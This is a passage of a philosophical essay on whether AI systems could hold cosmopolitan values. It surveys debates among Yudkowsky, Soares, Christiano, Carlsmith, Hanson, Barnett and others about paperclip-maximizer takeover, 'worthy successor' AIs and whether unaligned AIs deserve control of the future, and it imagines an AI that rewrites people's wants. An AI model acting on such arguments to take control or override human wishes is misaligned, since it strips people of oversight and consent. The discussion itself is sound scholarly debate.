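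Sutton's case is partly political. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him as saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", which he thinks would stifle cooperation. He told Patel that it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because others will want it to go differently.

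When Patel suggested raising AIs with good values, as parents raise children, Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that parents teach honesty without waiting for everyone to agree about morality. Sutton accepted this and added that any change should be voluntary. That is a good principle and also a value, and it would count against a machine that turned unwilling people into paperclips, but equally against a succession that most people didn't want.

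### A reply from other cosmopolitans

Yudkowsky thinks critics of this kind misunderstand his position. His entry on cosmopolitan value begins with the lesson they accuse him of missing. Many times in history, people have found strangers' ways repugnant or baffling and later discovered that the strangers had good things of their own. A cosmopolitan learns from this to accept in advance that other beings may have valuable lives, even when those lives are hard to understand. Yudkowsky sees why someone who has learned this lesson would distrust anyone who won't let AIs build whatever civilization they like.

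Yudkowsky answers that he and his colleagues are cosmopolitans too. They also grew up on science fiction in which bigoted humans mistreat friendly machines, and they would be fine with a weird galaxy full of non-organic beings who enjoyed their daily lives in ways we couldn't follow. But a paperclip maximizer wouldn't build that. He predicts that if the critics really understood what was happening in a universe it had taken over, they would be as horrified as he is. On his account, the two sides agree about how far to widen the circle of concern but disagree about what such a machine would do.

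The paperclips stand for a much larger class of goals. Yudkowsky thinks an AI with randomly chosen goals would almost certainly achieve at most a tiny fraction of the value its resources could produce, even as judged by someone who understood everything and tried to be as embracing as possible.

Nate Soares, who leads the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argued in 2023 that cosmopolitan values "don't come free". He thinks people take him to be saying that AIs should like vanilla ice cream because he does. He wants to pass on only his inclusive wishes, such as for everyone to have ice cream they enjoy and for alien minds to feel alien satisfaction when they get what they want, and not selfish tastes like a preference for vanilla. When his critics say that an AI will work out its own good path, he thinks they are assuming it will come to share those wishes by itself.

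One of his parables is about an ant queen. Spacefaring humans meet her horde and greet the drones as fellow minds. The drones explain that only the queen is sentient, and that they would like to kill the humans for their resources but will trade instead because the humans are too strong. The humans ask whether the queen cares what other sentient beings want, and the drones reply that such concern is a human idea. Humans can care about the queen's welfare without giving her any reason to care about theirs.

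In his other parable, two engineers agree that their AI's goals will surely be too complicated for it to do anything as dull as making paperclips. The AI takes over and fills the universe with elaborate puppet shows, no two alike, that no one watches. Complexity was easy to get, but it wasn't what the engineers wanted.

Soares admits the origin claim unusually plainly when he concludes that the wish to include every mind is a human one, "written in our hearts" and nowhere else in the universe. Marcus Aurelius expected any reasoner to find the common law, and Kant thought reason would bind a being with strange goals. Soares expects neither, so his ant queen makes no error when she ignores us. He holds that a value can come from one species and still include every mind. He wants to pass this one on because nobody else can be relied on to have it.

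### What a good future has to contain

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Most of it concerns the threat to people now alive, but *Losing the Future*, part of its online supplement, describes what might come afterwards. They imagine a region of space ten thousand light years in radius where machines have enclosed every star to harvest its energy, perhaps to make tiny titanium cubes, and nobody is happy about it.

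They are careful to say that such a future doesn't fail by being unfamiliar. They don't much care whether our descendants have two eyes or five. They do require several things:

- Somebody must be conscious, which rules out the cubes.
- The conscious beings must be happy and feel such things as joy and wonder.
- Their happiness must be complicated and connected with the events of their lives, which rules out a drugged stupor.
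- They must care about one another.
- They must not do the same things over and over.

Yudkowsky and Soares sum up the wish as galaxies full of beings who care about one another and have fun. They would see an incomprehensible tragedy, compared with what might have been, if an AI instead filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each at its maximum forever. Under Sidgwick's theory, the AI seems to be right to do exactly this, if nothing else turns matter into pleasure as efficiently.

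Yet the list isn't especially human. Yudkowsky's own Superhappies, who learn, explore, make friends and grieve for strangers, seem to meet every item, although part of the point of the story was that humans might not want to become like them. So we can use the list to identify which futures would be wastelands, but not to decide which of the others we should want.

Whether consciousness would survive in a world of machines is partly a factual question. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that an efficient mind doesn't need it, just as the chess computer Deep Blue didn't need pleasure or pain, and they put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly below 50%. Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, suggests that the market might supply it, since customers who want their AIs to have experiences will pay more for that, perhaps 5%. The AI researcher Katja Grace replied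 that people might actually prefer assistants, cooks and chauffeurs who felt nothing. Many people would indeed rather not be responsible for a cook's suffering, and the simplest way to avoid that is to buy one that can't suffer.

### Whose horror?

People who fear a paperclip maximizer predict that it would fill the galaxies with paperclips and that "we would be horrified if we understood." The second prediction is about people rather than the machine, and nobody can check it without first deciding who "we" are and what would count as understanding.

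This hardly matters for plain paperclips, because Hanson asks for lives as content or meaningful as human ones, and a universe of paperclips contains no lives. He reportedly objects that the maximizer is a "cartoonish extreme" that no evolutionary setting would promote. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, says that even unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and share human social and moral concepts. He therefore sees little reason to think them less deserving of life and liberty "from a cosmopolitan moral perspective", and would give them some control of the future, as he would human children who didn't share his exact values. His argument would lose its premise if he became convinced that the AIs would feel nothing and want only cubes. Yudkowsky describes his disagreement with people like Hanson and Barnett fairly.

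But most imaginable futures aren't filled only with paperclips. The table shows how four judges evaluate four of these futures. Each judge knows all the facts and has reflected for as long as necessary.

| Future | Sidgwick | Kant | Yudkowsky and Soares | A paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips and nobody aware of them | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless | Perfect |
| Tiny brains at maximum pleasure | Perhaps the best possible | No moral community | A tragedy | A waste of metal |
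| Programs that make laws and keep promises but feel nothing | Worthless | A kingdom of ends | Empty | A waste of metal |
| Varied people who love one another and have fun | Good, but short of the maximum | A kingdom of ends, if they treat one another justly | What they hope for | A waste of metal |

The human judges agree about the paperclips, which is why the example persuades nearly everybody. They disagree about the tiny brains and the unfeeling lawmakers, and more facts wouldn't help, because they already have the facts. More facts wouldn't change the maximizer's mind either. It could understand the fourth future completely, including its jokes, and still regret that the steel wasn't made into paperclips.

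So it matters whose reflection Yudkowsky means to consult. A reader of Soares's 2023 essay pointed out that many effective altruists had concluded on reflection that only pleasure counts. The process horrified him but evidently not them, since they hadn't stopped. He expected an AI's reflection to look even worse to outsiders, but no worse to the AI itself. Street's point that people reflect from the values they already have gives reason to expect the same.

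Yudkowsky's answer is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humans would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wished to be. It starts from all living humans. In the discussion of a 2022 essay by Soares, one participant defended giving them equal weight on the grounds that this is simple and unlikely to cause controversy. These are sensible reasons for a treaty, but they settle who counts, and how much, by agreement among humans. Animals and programs would get a say only if the humans, after reflecting, decided to give them one.

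The same participant predicted that extrapolating from his own brain alone would give the same answer as extrapolating from everyone's, partly because he would choose to consult everyone else. Perhaps he would, but a woman who believes that God has revealed one law for all humanity might, on reflection, want to consult only God. Whether she would change her mind is in a sense an empirical question, but the answer depends on how much of her faith the procedure lets her keep while she reflects, which the procedure's designers must decide.

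According to Lantz, Hanson and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz ran into this difficulty when discussing the past. Mowshowitz thought most ancient people would come to endorse most of our values, including the end of slavery, if they saw our world. Hanson listed what might upset them: nobody worships their gods, the young talk back to their elders, and people put romance before duty to family. Mowshowitz replied that much ancient worship was transactional, so someone who learned there was no longer a practical reason to worship Apollo wouldn't mind that people had stopped. That might be true of a merchant who sacrificed before voyages, but a priestess who loved the god could know everything the merchant knew and still think the modern world desolate.

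This also weakens the lesson that Yudkowsky and his critics both draw from history. When people look back at earlier prejudices and call the change progress, they are judging by the values that won. A civilization of paperclip maximizers could judge us the same way. Most of us would rightly ignore their verdict, but then we can't treat later generations' approval as evidence that a change was good.

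### Where to stop

According to Lantz, Hanson challenges anyone who tries to say what must survive. Suppose a woman loves a certain song. She may not mind if people forget it, provided they still like hip hop. She may not mind losing hip hop if there is still music, or losing music if people still enjoy something difficult and expressive that takes skill. The more general the value she wants preserved, the stranger the descendants who could satisfy it. Hanson says he knows of no principle for choosing where to stop.

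Soares includes only minds that feel satisfaction when they get what they want. A broader standard would include anything that achieves its goals, even a paperclip maximizer. He would presumably object that the broader standard leaves out whatever made the narrower ones worth caring about, and nearly everyone would agree. But he can't support this objection by calling his own standard more inclusive, because the other one is broader. Grace gave Hanson a plainer answer, that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value.

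Hanson also limits which futures he would accept, though his lower standards make this less obvious. He wants lives that are about as good, to the people living them, as human lives have been. His position is therefore close to Soares's, and his charge of partiality also applies to him, in a milder form.

A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a wider gap. Some people hold a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AIs might seem empty of what we care about today, even if the AIs reflected carefully on morality and did nothing offensive. Others think a great future must differ radically from the present, including in its values and perhaps in who lives there. The writer Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" is one version of this view. Soares is closer to the second group than his critics assume, since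 he has written that he wants our children to have "values and goals that would make me boggle". But he still needs to distinguish values that would make him boggle from values that would horrify him, which might be hard for a person a billion years out of date.

### No official version

Tamsin Leake, who also works on AI alignment, accepts this situation more cheerfully than most. In a 2023 post, she says that she loves cosmopolitanism and wants an egalitarian utopia where everyone is free and nobody has to adopt her way of life. She adds that this is her own very specific version of cosmopolitanism, full of human ideas and ideas from her culture, and that no version is canonical.

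Leake thinks people expect the right values to be simple and elegant because they rightly prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. She replies that a simple theory *of* a person's values is better than a complicated one that fits no better, but the values themselves may be complicated. Hers include love, art, friendship, comfort and diversity, and she wouldn't replace art with something that served its purpose better, because she doesn't value art for serving a purpose.

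People who look for a neutral formula often suggest a "value handshake", in which all agents merge their goals into one compromise, much as the Superhappies proposed. Leake points out that cosmopolitans disagree about who "everyone" is and how to resolve conflicts. They also can't settle these disagreements neutrally, since any method they might use would itself rest on somebody's ideas. A handshake could also leave out beings whose lives matter but who have no bargaining power, such as cows, while a greedy superintelligence would have an enormous amount.

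Leake rejects the proposal that the good is complexity, which starts from the idea that the trouble with paperclips is their simplicity. A machine that maximized complexity, Leake argues, would fill the universe with random noise. A page of random letters takes more information to describe exactly than a page of a novel, because nobody can guess the next letter from the ones before it.

### Values that look the same from everywhere

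One reader of Leake's post replied that we generally prefer worldviews that don't need revising depending on where or when we are, and that the same is plausibly true of values. This is the most direct defence of neutrality in the debate. Physicists gave up the idea that the Earth is a special place and got better theories. Perhaps a value that mentions no special place is better in the same way.

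To test this, ask whether everybody who held a given value would be aiming at the same result.

| Value | Same aim for everyone who holds it? | Concern beyond the holder's own group? |
|---|---|---|
| Look after your own family | No | No |
| Relieve suffering wherever it is | Yes | Yes |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Yes | No |
| Serve the human race | Yes | Only if the holder isn't human |

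Relieving suffering passes the invariance test, and favouring one's family fails. But a paperclip maximizer also passes, because it has the same aim on Earth as in another galaxy, so invariance can't be a reason to prefer cosmopolitanism to paperclips. "Serve the human race" passes too, since an alien who adopted it would serve us and not her own people. A value can therefore favour one species and still be the same from every standpoint.

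The test also rejects more than it should. Mencius and Appiah both think that a parent should care most about her own children. Everyone can follow this same rule, but it gives each parent a different aim. Partial love therefore passes the test if invariance means one rule for all, but fails, along with most of what people value in a family, if it means one goal for all. Someone has to choose between these meanings, and Sidgwick and Appiah would choose differently.

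The comparison with physics doesn't work for evidence. Physicists trust that a law holds everywhere because they can repeat an experiment elsewhere and see whether the law fails. It's hard to say what would count as a value failing on Mars, unless the Martians' disapproval counts, in which case the paperclip maximizer's disapproval would count too.

Another reader objected that if Leake's values depend on her culture, she would have been equally happy with different ones had she been born elsewhere. That is probably true, but she would also have loved different people, and that gives her no reason to love her friends any less.

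### Every value at once

Embracing all values and favouring none might seem more neutral still, but it would seem to leave a person with no preferences, so that anything would go. The participant who defended coherent extrapolated volition made this point in the same discussion, while noting that cosmopolitanism encourages people to tolerate or even welcome other values. A confused reader had asked what "value" meant in Soares's essay, which sorted futures by how much of their potential value they would achieve and counted 95% or more as a strong utopia. The answer was to use one's own conception of what is good.

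Suppose one mind wants as many burning stars as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each burning star counts as +1 for the first mind and −1 for the second, the total is zero however many stars burn. Every possible goal has an opposite like this, so a judge who gave equal weight to all possible goals would rank all futures equally, including the one in which everybody is in agony.

Counting only the goals that somebody has avoids the tie, because hardly anyone wants the stars put out. But then the result depends on which minds exist, so anyone who can build minds can change it. A cosmopolitan can instead restrict which goals count, for example by excluding cruel ones. The participant described the remaining problem by asking what an ideal cosmopolitan value system would imply about different ways of diverging from it, and any answer would have to rely on that system's own values.

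Leake and one of her readers discussed a more practical arrangement, in which people negotiate shared norms and otherwise do as they like in private. She had once designed a similar utopia, where everyone has a private garden of computing power and all interactions are voluntary. She thought some values must still apply inside every garden, because nobody should be free to create suffering beings there. A paperclip maximizer could have a garden too, and would harm nobody there as long as it couldn't get out. Kant would think we owed it a garden if it could really set its own ends, while Sidgwick would first ask whether it got any pleasure from the paperclips.

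## An AI that cares about other minds in its own way

Soares thinks that the wish to include every mind is a human one, and that an AI will have it only if people manage to pass it on. But an AI might come to care about other minds in its own way, without copying humans or being as indifferent as the paperclip maximizer. Whether such an AI could be as cosmopolitan as a human depends on what caring about another mind involves. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued about that with Soares in the comments on Soares's 2023 essay.

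### What the cows want

Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist, and deliberately left sentience out of the definition. In his example, a kind person wants the actual cows to get what they want, and tries not to do anything to them that they would find perverse if they understood it. Someone who merely likes the look of cows in a meadow might be happier with well-designed cow-shaped objects. Christiano thought humans have a little of this kindness, since they kill cows to achieve other goals but not for arbitrarily trivial reasons. He guessed that humanity would set aside well over a millionth of its resources for the wishes of weak agents, and asked whether an AI might set aside a trillionth.

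Soares answered that the definition leaves too much open. An AI might grant people's wishes in a way that left only the most careful wishers alive and well. If it set out to satisfy a baby, it might not let the baby grow up. It could go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after long reflection. Soares hopes for the last, but thinks it is a narrow target among all the ways of "satisfying preferences".

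He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend five dollars to give every fish what it wants, but not if the same money could help the fish grow into beings that understand friendship. He guessed that if people met a young alien civilization, they would teach it the meaning of friendship before granting its wishes.

Christiano replied that a helper can ask the creatures what they think of the proposed help, and should try something else if they dislike it. He allowed that some utilitarians might "help" people in ways most people consider as bad as murder, but he thought this was unusual, and that respecting someone's wishes usually means respecting their autonomy. Respecting their wishes doesn't require a theory of what they would want after ideal reflection.

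This is a good answer for adults who can talk. Soares replied that creatures without consistent preferences may agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Suppose an AI offers a widower relief from his grief, then from worrying about his children, then from missing them when they are away. He accepts each one, and after ten such offers he no longer visits anyone.

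Another participant suggested that a helper who was afraid of doing harm could leave the aliens alone. He thought that doing right by someone means whatever that person would mean by "doing right by me". That works for the widower on the first day, but by the tenth it's less clear which version of him to consult, and the baby doesn't yet mean anything by the phrase.

One commenter objected that "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" all hide assumptions, and expected a much more capable mind to find these words as confused as we find talk of gods in the sky and spirits that make plants grow. Someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked that later people set nothing aside for the spirits, but the later people don't feel that they gave up a value, because they no longer think the spirits exist. The commenter also said he didn't really know what it means for a rat to want something,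 and that he might come to see no reason to favour minds that happen to exist over minds that could exist. Another participant felt obliged to respect the artistic intent of bacterial genomes, and wanted all bacteria to go vegan and survive, which infuriated their friends.

Christiano is right that people can care about a creature without settling any of this. Parents look after babies without a theory of preferences. But they rely on their own ideas of what a baby needs, and an AI would have to rely on its own. So two helpers can both be sincerely kind and treat the same creature very differently.

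### Who deserves the keys

Christiano had already asked in a 2018 essay which AIs people should be happy to leave the universe to, even if those AIs didn't share their values. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. He guessed that AIs that don't share human values would recover about a quarter of the value people would lose by failing to align AI, but said that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%.

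Christiano distinguished between an AI being a moral patient, which it would be wrong to mistreat, and an AI wanting things that would be good if they came about. Compassionate people tend to confuse the two. A program that suffers deserves compassion, but its suffering is no reason to let it decide what happens to the galaxies. Optimists compare AIs to children, who go out into the world and make their own strange art. Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare them to companies, in which case our successor might be an automated PepsiCo pursuing a distorted version of profit.

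*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later analysis of Christiano's essay, describes an AI that may be valuable "by its own and even by our lights". Christiano connected the two standpoints through the golden rule. He would hesitate to harm the people of another star system for the same reasons he would hesitate to harm another country, and he doubted that small details, such as their planets being a tenth smaller than ours, would make much difference to their worth.

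He then imagined a trade. Each civilization simulates the evolution of another one, shows the simulated people the real world when they are almost as mature as their makers, and hands over control. If everybody did this, civilizations would swap worlds, and none would need to run a large risk of extinction. But selfish civilizations would accept a new world and keep their old one. So a civilization should first test whether the simulated people are nice, meaning willing to make the same trade themselves. One commenter pointed out that the simulated people must also check that their own successors are nice, since handing their world to just anyone amounts to giving it to a random civilization.

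The same commenter noted that this definition is recursive, because "nice" appears on both sides of it. Besides being a technical problem, the recursion lets groups with very different values satisfy the definition. Suppose some civilizations hand over control only to civilizations that honour their ancestors, and others only to civilizations that eat no meat. Both groups fit, since each hands over control only to civilizations that are "nice" by its own standard. Mutual recognition can hold a group together, but an outsider can't use it to tell which group, if either, cares about other minds.

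Another reader proposed that a good successor is one whose wishes I could imagine having if only inessential facts about me were different, but admitted having no good answer to which facts are essential. A Stoic might say that only reason is essential, while someone who loves her family would give a longer list.

### The neighbours who like paperclips

Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, asks what separates a decent person from Clippy, the paperclip maximizer. Better taste in what to maximize can't be the whole answer, because a utilitarian with unlimited power would also have a reason to kill everybody. Human bodies are an inefficient way to use atoms to produce pleasure. If a person cares only about filling the universe with the right pattern, then existing people are in the way, whatever the pattern is.

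The missing quality, which Carlsmith calls niceness, is giving other beings' preferences some weight in themselves. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons may outweigh it. This reason holds whether or not the aliens' lives contain anything the nice person likes.

The extreme version is pure preference utilitarianism, which aims only to satisfy everyone's preferences and adds none of its own. It can appeal to people who don't believe in objective values and would hate to impose their own arbitrary will on the world. Carlsmith thinks it fails in three cases. If the preferences of merely possible people count, it could oblige someone to spend everything on creating beings who are very easy to please. If there are enough paperclippers, everybody else has to help make paperclips. And a sadist's wish to watch a prisoner suffer counts in favour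 of hurting the prisoner. A nice agent therefore has to decide which preferences get weight and how much, and it can't settle that by appealing to other people's preferences.

To illustrate what being nice requires, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. Its members are kind, cooperative and careful to obey the law, and they spend their money on paperclips. A liberal leaves them alone as long as they aren't hurting anyone. Carlsmith calls the wish to interfere a "meddling preference", since it concerns what other people do with what is properly theirs. He would also leave alone an alien civilization that spends everything on paperclips and contains no suffering.

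Then the collectors, who are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, grow powerful entirely through honest trade. Everyone else keeps a secure home and far more than people have today, but most of the galaxies will become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. He also thinks it would be a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their things, closer to losing a race to settle empty land. It would justify competing with the collectors but not attacking them.

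He applies the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what all living humans would want after reflection. Suppose by then people share the world with AIs that are moral patients and have very different values. Leaving them out because they aren't human would be speciesism, and if the reason is instead that their values would make the future worse by human standards, that would also be a reason to leave out many humans, and eventually everyone except the programmers.

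Carlsmith is unusually open to extending tolerance to AIs that feel nothing. He imagines aliens who decide that we aren't "schmonscious" because our introspection lacks some exact mechanism that theirs has. We would want them to hesitate before treating us as objects. A reader objected that this argument conflates the claim that we can't be sure which AIs are sentient with the claim that sentience is the wrong test. The example is unsettling because we know that the aliens have missed something, so it seems to support the first claim more than the second.

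Carlsmith doesn't expect many other agents to converge on this ethic, and he says that drawing its lines probably requires specific human values, or at least values that are not fully universal. He also thinks it isn't enough for a good future, because a society could respect everyone's property and pass its laws democratically while love and joy disappeared from it.

### What his readers disputed

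Several readers thought the argument relied too much on the choice of paperclips. One pointed out that people can often admire a stamp collection or a death metal record they would never want themselves, and that paperclips are a deliberately dull example, like tyres or bank statements. If each paperclip stood for an important moment in its collector's life, the collection would start to look almost spiritual. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* similarly argues that, in the wider debate, the stereotype of the maximizer does much to convince people that unaligned AIs would create little of value.

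Another reader went in the opposite direction and asked why the sect seems harmless. He answered that its members are human, so they would have favourite brands, heroes, rival factions who scorned one another, and grandchildren who lost interest. The criticism is fair, because the thought experiment is good evidence that we should tolerate people with a strange hobby, but weaker evidence that we should tolerate a machine that cares about nothing else.

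The idea of boundaries raised more problems. Parents tell a child what to eat, send her to school and have her vaccinated, all of which cross her boundaries. Abuse is different because it harms her, so anyone who wants to use boundaries needs a view about harm first. The same reader added that someone could make huge numbers of the simplest being whose boundaries count, and so block whatever they liked. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, explained that some people expect respect for boundaries to fade anyway, because humans cooperate partly out of a need for allies, while an AI might be able to copy itself instead.

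Roger Dearnaley defended utilitarianism by arguing that people like being left alone in their own homes, so a utilitarian who adds up what everyone values will already give weight to liberty. But liberty then counts only as much as people like it, so a large enough crowd of meddlers would outweigh the man with the television.

Carlsmith's exchange with the computer scientist Wei Dai bears most directly on standpoints. Dai argued that humans should keep control until they have worked out what is right, perhaps after millions of years, because they could share power with AIs later but couldn't take it back. Carlsmith answered that the programmers could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity, since they could share it later if they concluded on reflection that sharing was right.

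Dai thought the cases were different. Small groups trying to solve morality on their own have a poor record, and humanity as a whole is the only group known to have made lasting progress in philosophy. Nobody has comparable evidence about AIs. This is a reasonable ground for caution, but AIs could begin to build a record of their own. Another reader asked why the same argument doesn't protect the AIs' options, since they might be the better philosophers.

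Leake proposed a rule for dividing the future. A paperclip maximizer should get some paperclips, but only as many as it would have got if things had gone fairly, and a dictator should gain nothing extra by ruling ruthlessly. The rule's main attraction is that it treats humans and machines alike, but it needs an account of what a fair history would have looked like.

### Four AIs with one difference each

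We can more easily judge whether an AI could be as cosmopolitan as a human by starting with a human cosmopolitan and changing one of her choices at a time. Suppose she cares about every being that can feel, thinks it good for each of them to get what it wants, and gives each individual equal weight. When their wants conflict, she shares out whatever is scarce, and she never forces anyone to accept a change they refuse. Many people would want to amend this view, but the comparison needs a fixed starting point. Each AI below agrees with her about everything except the choice shown.

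| | The difference | By its own lights | By the human's lights | By the lights of those it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Scope: counts whatever makes plans, feeling or not | Fairer than humans, who ignore unfeeling programs | Wider for programs, narrower for babies and shrimp | Programs gain, while babies and shrimp lose and can't complain |
| Archivist | Goods: a life goes well if someone keeps a complete record of it | Devoted to everybody | Fair, but generous with the wrong thing | Harmless and mostly useless |
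| Census-taker | Weights: every species counts equally | Fair to every way of life | Unfair to members of large species | Herons gain and people lose |
| Peacemaker | Conflict rule: alters wants until they fit together | Ends every quarrel | A conqueror | They refuse beforehand and approve afterwards |

Planner would protect most babies because their parents make plans for them, but it would do nothing for an orphan whom nobody had plans for. It would see the human's concern for shrimp as she might see concern for a river. As with the earlier systems that counted reasoners and feelers, neither view covers everything the other does, so neither is simply wider.

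In the drought, Archivist would carefully measure every thirsty heron and share out its cameras evenly. It could ask the cattle what they wanted and learn that they wanted water, but it would then think, much as Soares did about the fish, that they might get something better than what they want. This makes Archivist uncomfortable to laugh at, since the human has probably also given somebody a book they didn't want because she was sure it would do them good.

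Census-taker and the human disagree about whether to divide resources equally among individuals or among species. Suppose 600 people, 200 cattle and 100 herons need to divide 9,000 hectares of land. The human gives each individual 10 hectares, so the people get 6,000. Census-taker gives each species 3,000, or 5 hectares for each person, 15 for each cow and 30 for each heron. People would find this outrageous. But if they doubled their numbers, the human's method would raise their share from two-thirds of the land to four-fifths, while Census-taker's would keep it at one-third. Census-taker can reasonably question whether a species should gain land by breeding.

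Peacemaker is the hardest to judge. Two sisters both want to live in their late mother's house. The human would have them draw lots, and one sister would lose. Peacemaker alters the younger sister so that she prefers a flat in town, and both get what they want. The Superhappies settled their differences in roughly this way. The younger sister would refuse if asked beforehand, but a month later she is grateful. Christiano's advice to ask the beneficiaries assumes that the helper asks before acting. Asking first seems right for the sister, but many adults are glad they learned to read, even though they fought it as children.

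C. S. Lewis worried that some humans might do this to their descendants. In the essay that follows "Being nicer than Clippy", Carlsmith discusses *The Abolition of Man*, in which Lewis argues that every culture has recognised one objective moral law. Lewis thinks a teacher who believes in this law passes on something that binds him as well as his pupils, as old birds teach young ones to fly, while a teacher who doesn't can only shape his pupils to suit himself, as a poultry-keeper does with his birds. Carlsmith objects to parts of the book, but he doesn't think tolerance alone answers the worry.

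Anyone who designs an AI's values is in a position a little like Peacemaker's, except that a mind that doesn't exist yet has no earlier wishes to override. So the designer has neither ignored a refusal nor received consent.

All four AIs give weight to strangers without limit, so each is cosmopolitan in the same sense as the human. An AI with alien values could therefore be as cosmopolitan as we are and still treat us in ways most of us would hate. It would also think we were wrong on exactly one point. We can't tell from the three choices it shares with the human whether the AI or the human is mistaken about the fourth.

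### Letting a system define the word

An admirer might describe a paperclip maximizer, which isn't on the list, in the same terms. If paperclips are the only things that count, the maximizer is perfectly cosmopolitan by its own standards, because it cares about all of them equally, whatever metal they are made of and whichever galaxy they are in. It would work as hard for a paperclip it will never see as for one nearby.

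A nationalist could also call himself cosmopolitan by saying that he gives full weight to everyone who counts, and that only his compatriots count. If each value system may decide who "everyone" refers to, then every system would qualify as caring about everyone. We would then learn nothing about an AI from hearing that it is cosmopolitan by its own standards, because every AI would be.

"In its own way" could permit two things. An AI may make the four choices by its own standards, as Archivist does when it decides what a good life is. Or it may decide by its own standards what "cosmopolitan" means. A cook who is generous by her own standards gives people plenty of what she thinks they ought to eat. If she may also define generosity as eating alone, calling her generous is meaningless. So "cosmopolitan" has to mean the same thing for every system, and the question is whether anyone can define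 it without building in human values.

### The least that would count

Christiano's and Carlsmith's definitions suggest that a cosmopolitan must at least give some weight to ends it doesn't share. Suppose an AI ranks futures by *P* + *wS*, where *P* is the number of paperclips in the universe and *S* is the number of other beings whose lives go as they want. The AI values each of those lives as much as *w* paperclips. The paperclip maximizer has *w* = 0, and any *w* above zero, however small, meets the condition.

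Suppose *w* = 1. Eight billion contented humans are then worth eight billion paperclips. At about a gram each, that is 8,000 tonnes of steel, roughly the weight of metal in the Eiffel Tower. If sparing humanity meant giving up more steel than that, the AI would do better by its own values to kill everyone, so nobody would want to live under it. Christiano instead measures the share of its resources that an agent sets aside for others. An AI that always set aside a trillionth would leave people something, however much steel it could make from that share. We therefore learn very little from the fact that an AI meets the condition until we know the size and form of the weight.

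The agent also has to give weight to others' ends for more than strategic reasons. The drones in Soares's parable traded with the humans because the humans were strong, and a maximizer would do the same. We can tell whether an agent gives weight to others' ends only by how it treats beings who can't repay or punish it, which is why Christiano used cows as his example.

Although humans came up with the condition, it only classifies value systems and doesn't require anyone to adopt human values. Saying that a tiger isn't a vegetarian doesn't imply that the tiger is making a mistake. Likewise, the maximizer isn't cosmopolitan, but its own values give it no reason to care about that.

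The word "ends" is a bigger problem. Sidgwick gives weight to a hen's pleasure and pain, but to her aims only insofar as they affect how she feels. Śāntideva wants to free people from craving rather than help them get what they crave. If "ends" is meant strictly, the condition rules out two of the most impartial thinkers and leaves mostly liberals, so it seems to assume a liberal standpoint without saying so.

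If we repair the definition by saying that a cosmopolitan gives weight to what is *good* for others, a missionary maximizer would still qualify. This imagined AI sincerely believes that becoming paperclips is the best thing that can happen to anybody, and it wants this for every being in the universe, for their own sake.

A third version does better. It requires that what an agent does for another being depend, at least partly and for that being's sake, on what that being wants or feels. Sidgwick passes, since he would treat a hen differently if cages didn't distress her. Śāntideva passes because he responds to suffering. The missionary fails because it would do the same to everyone, however they felt about it. Archivist would also fail if it recorded people against their wishes, but it passes because it accepts refusals. A missionary that accepted refusals would pass as well. It would be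 something like Carlsmith's neighbours, with a stack of boxes in the garage and an offer that people could turn down. The condition therefore excludes the maximizer but still allows an agent to love paperclips.

The condition doesn't rule out Peacemaker, who pays close attention to what people want before changing what they want. So it doesn't help determine the conflict rule, and a human who wants protection from Peacemaker will have to argue for that separately.

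The condition that an AI care about other minds still assumes a particular standpoint, though not a specifically human one, since cattle and herons have wants and feelings and an alien could too. It gives no credit for caring about a forest, which wants nothing, for its own sake. A commenter on *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* wondered whether even "all sentient beings" might be too anthropocentric. The condition also assumes that wants and feelings exist and that a judge can tell which beings have them. If an AI stopped believing in wants, as people have stopped believing in spirits that make plants grow, it would stop giving them weight and fail the condition. It would not feel that it had abandoned anyone, just as we don't feel that we have abandoned the spirits.

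## Bostrom's norms for all civilizations, and what language models make of them

Planner, Archivist, Census-taker and Peacemaker each disagree with a human cosmopolitan about one choice, and neither side can appeal to a higher authority. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that one may exist. He thinks the most powerful civilizations in existence may have norms of their own, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions, and that people should want their AIs to respect them. Norms agreed on by many kinds of minds would at least not be one species' rules applied to everyone else. Whether they would be free of any standpoint depends on who helped make them.

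### A host beyond the Earth

Bostrom's "cosmic host" is whatever entity or group of entities has preferences and agreements that "dominate at the largest scale". Its members might be civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligent AIs, people who run simulations, or gods. He thinks there probably is a host, mainly on three grounds:

- We may be living in a simulation. If advanced civilizations run enormous numbers of simulated histories, most people who seem to live in an early age like ours are inside one, and whoever runs ours belongs to the host.
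- The universe may be infinite. If it is also much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations.
- There may be many universes. Some theories of cosmic inflation predict them, and string theory seems to allow for them.

He adds that some religions posit powerful gods, and that humans may build a superintelligence that becomes part of a host.

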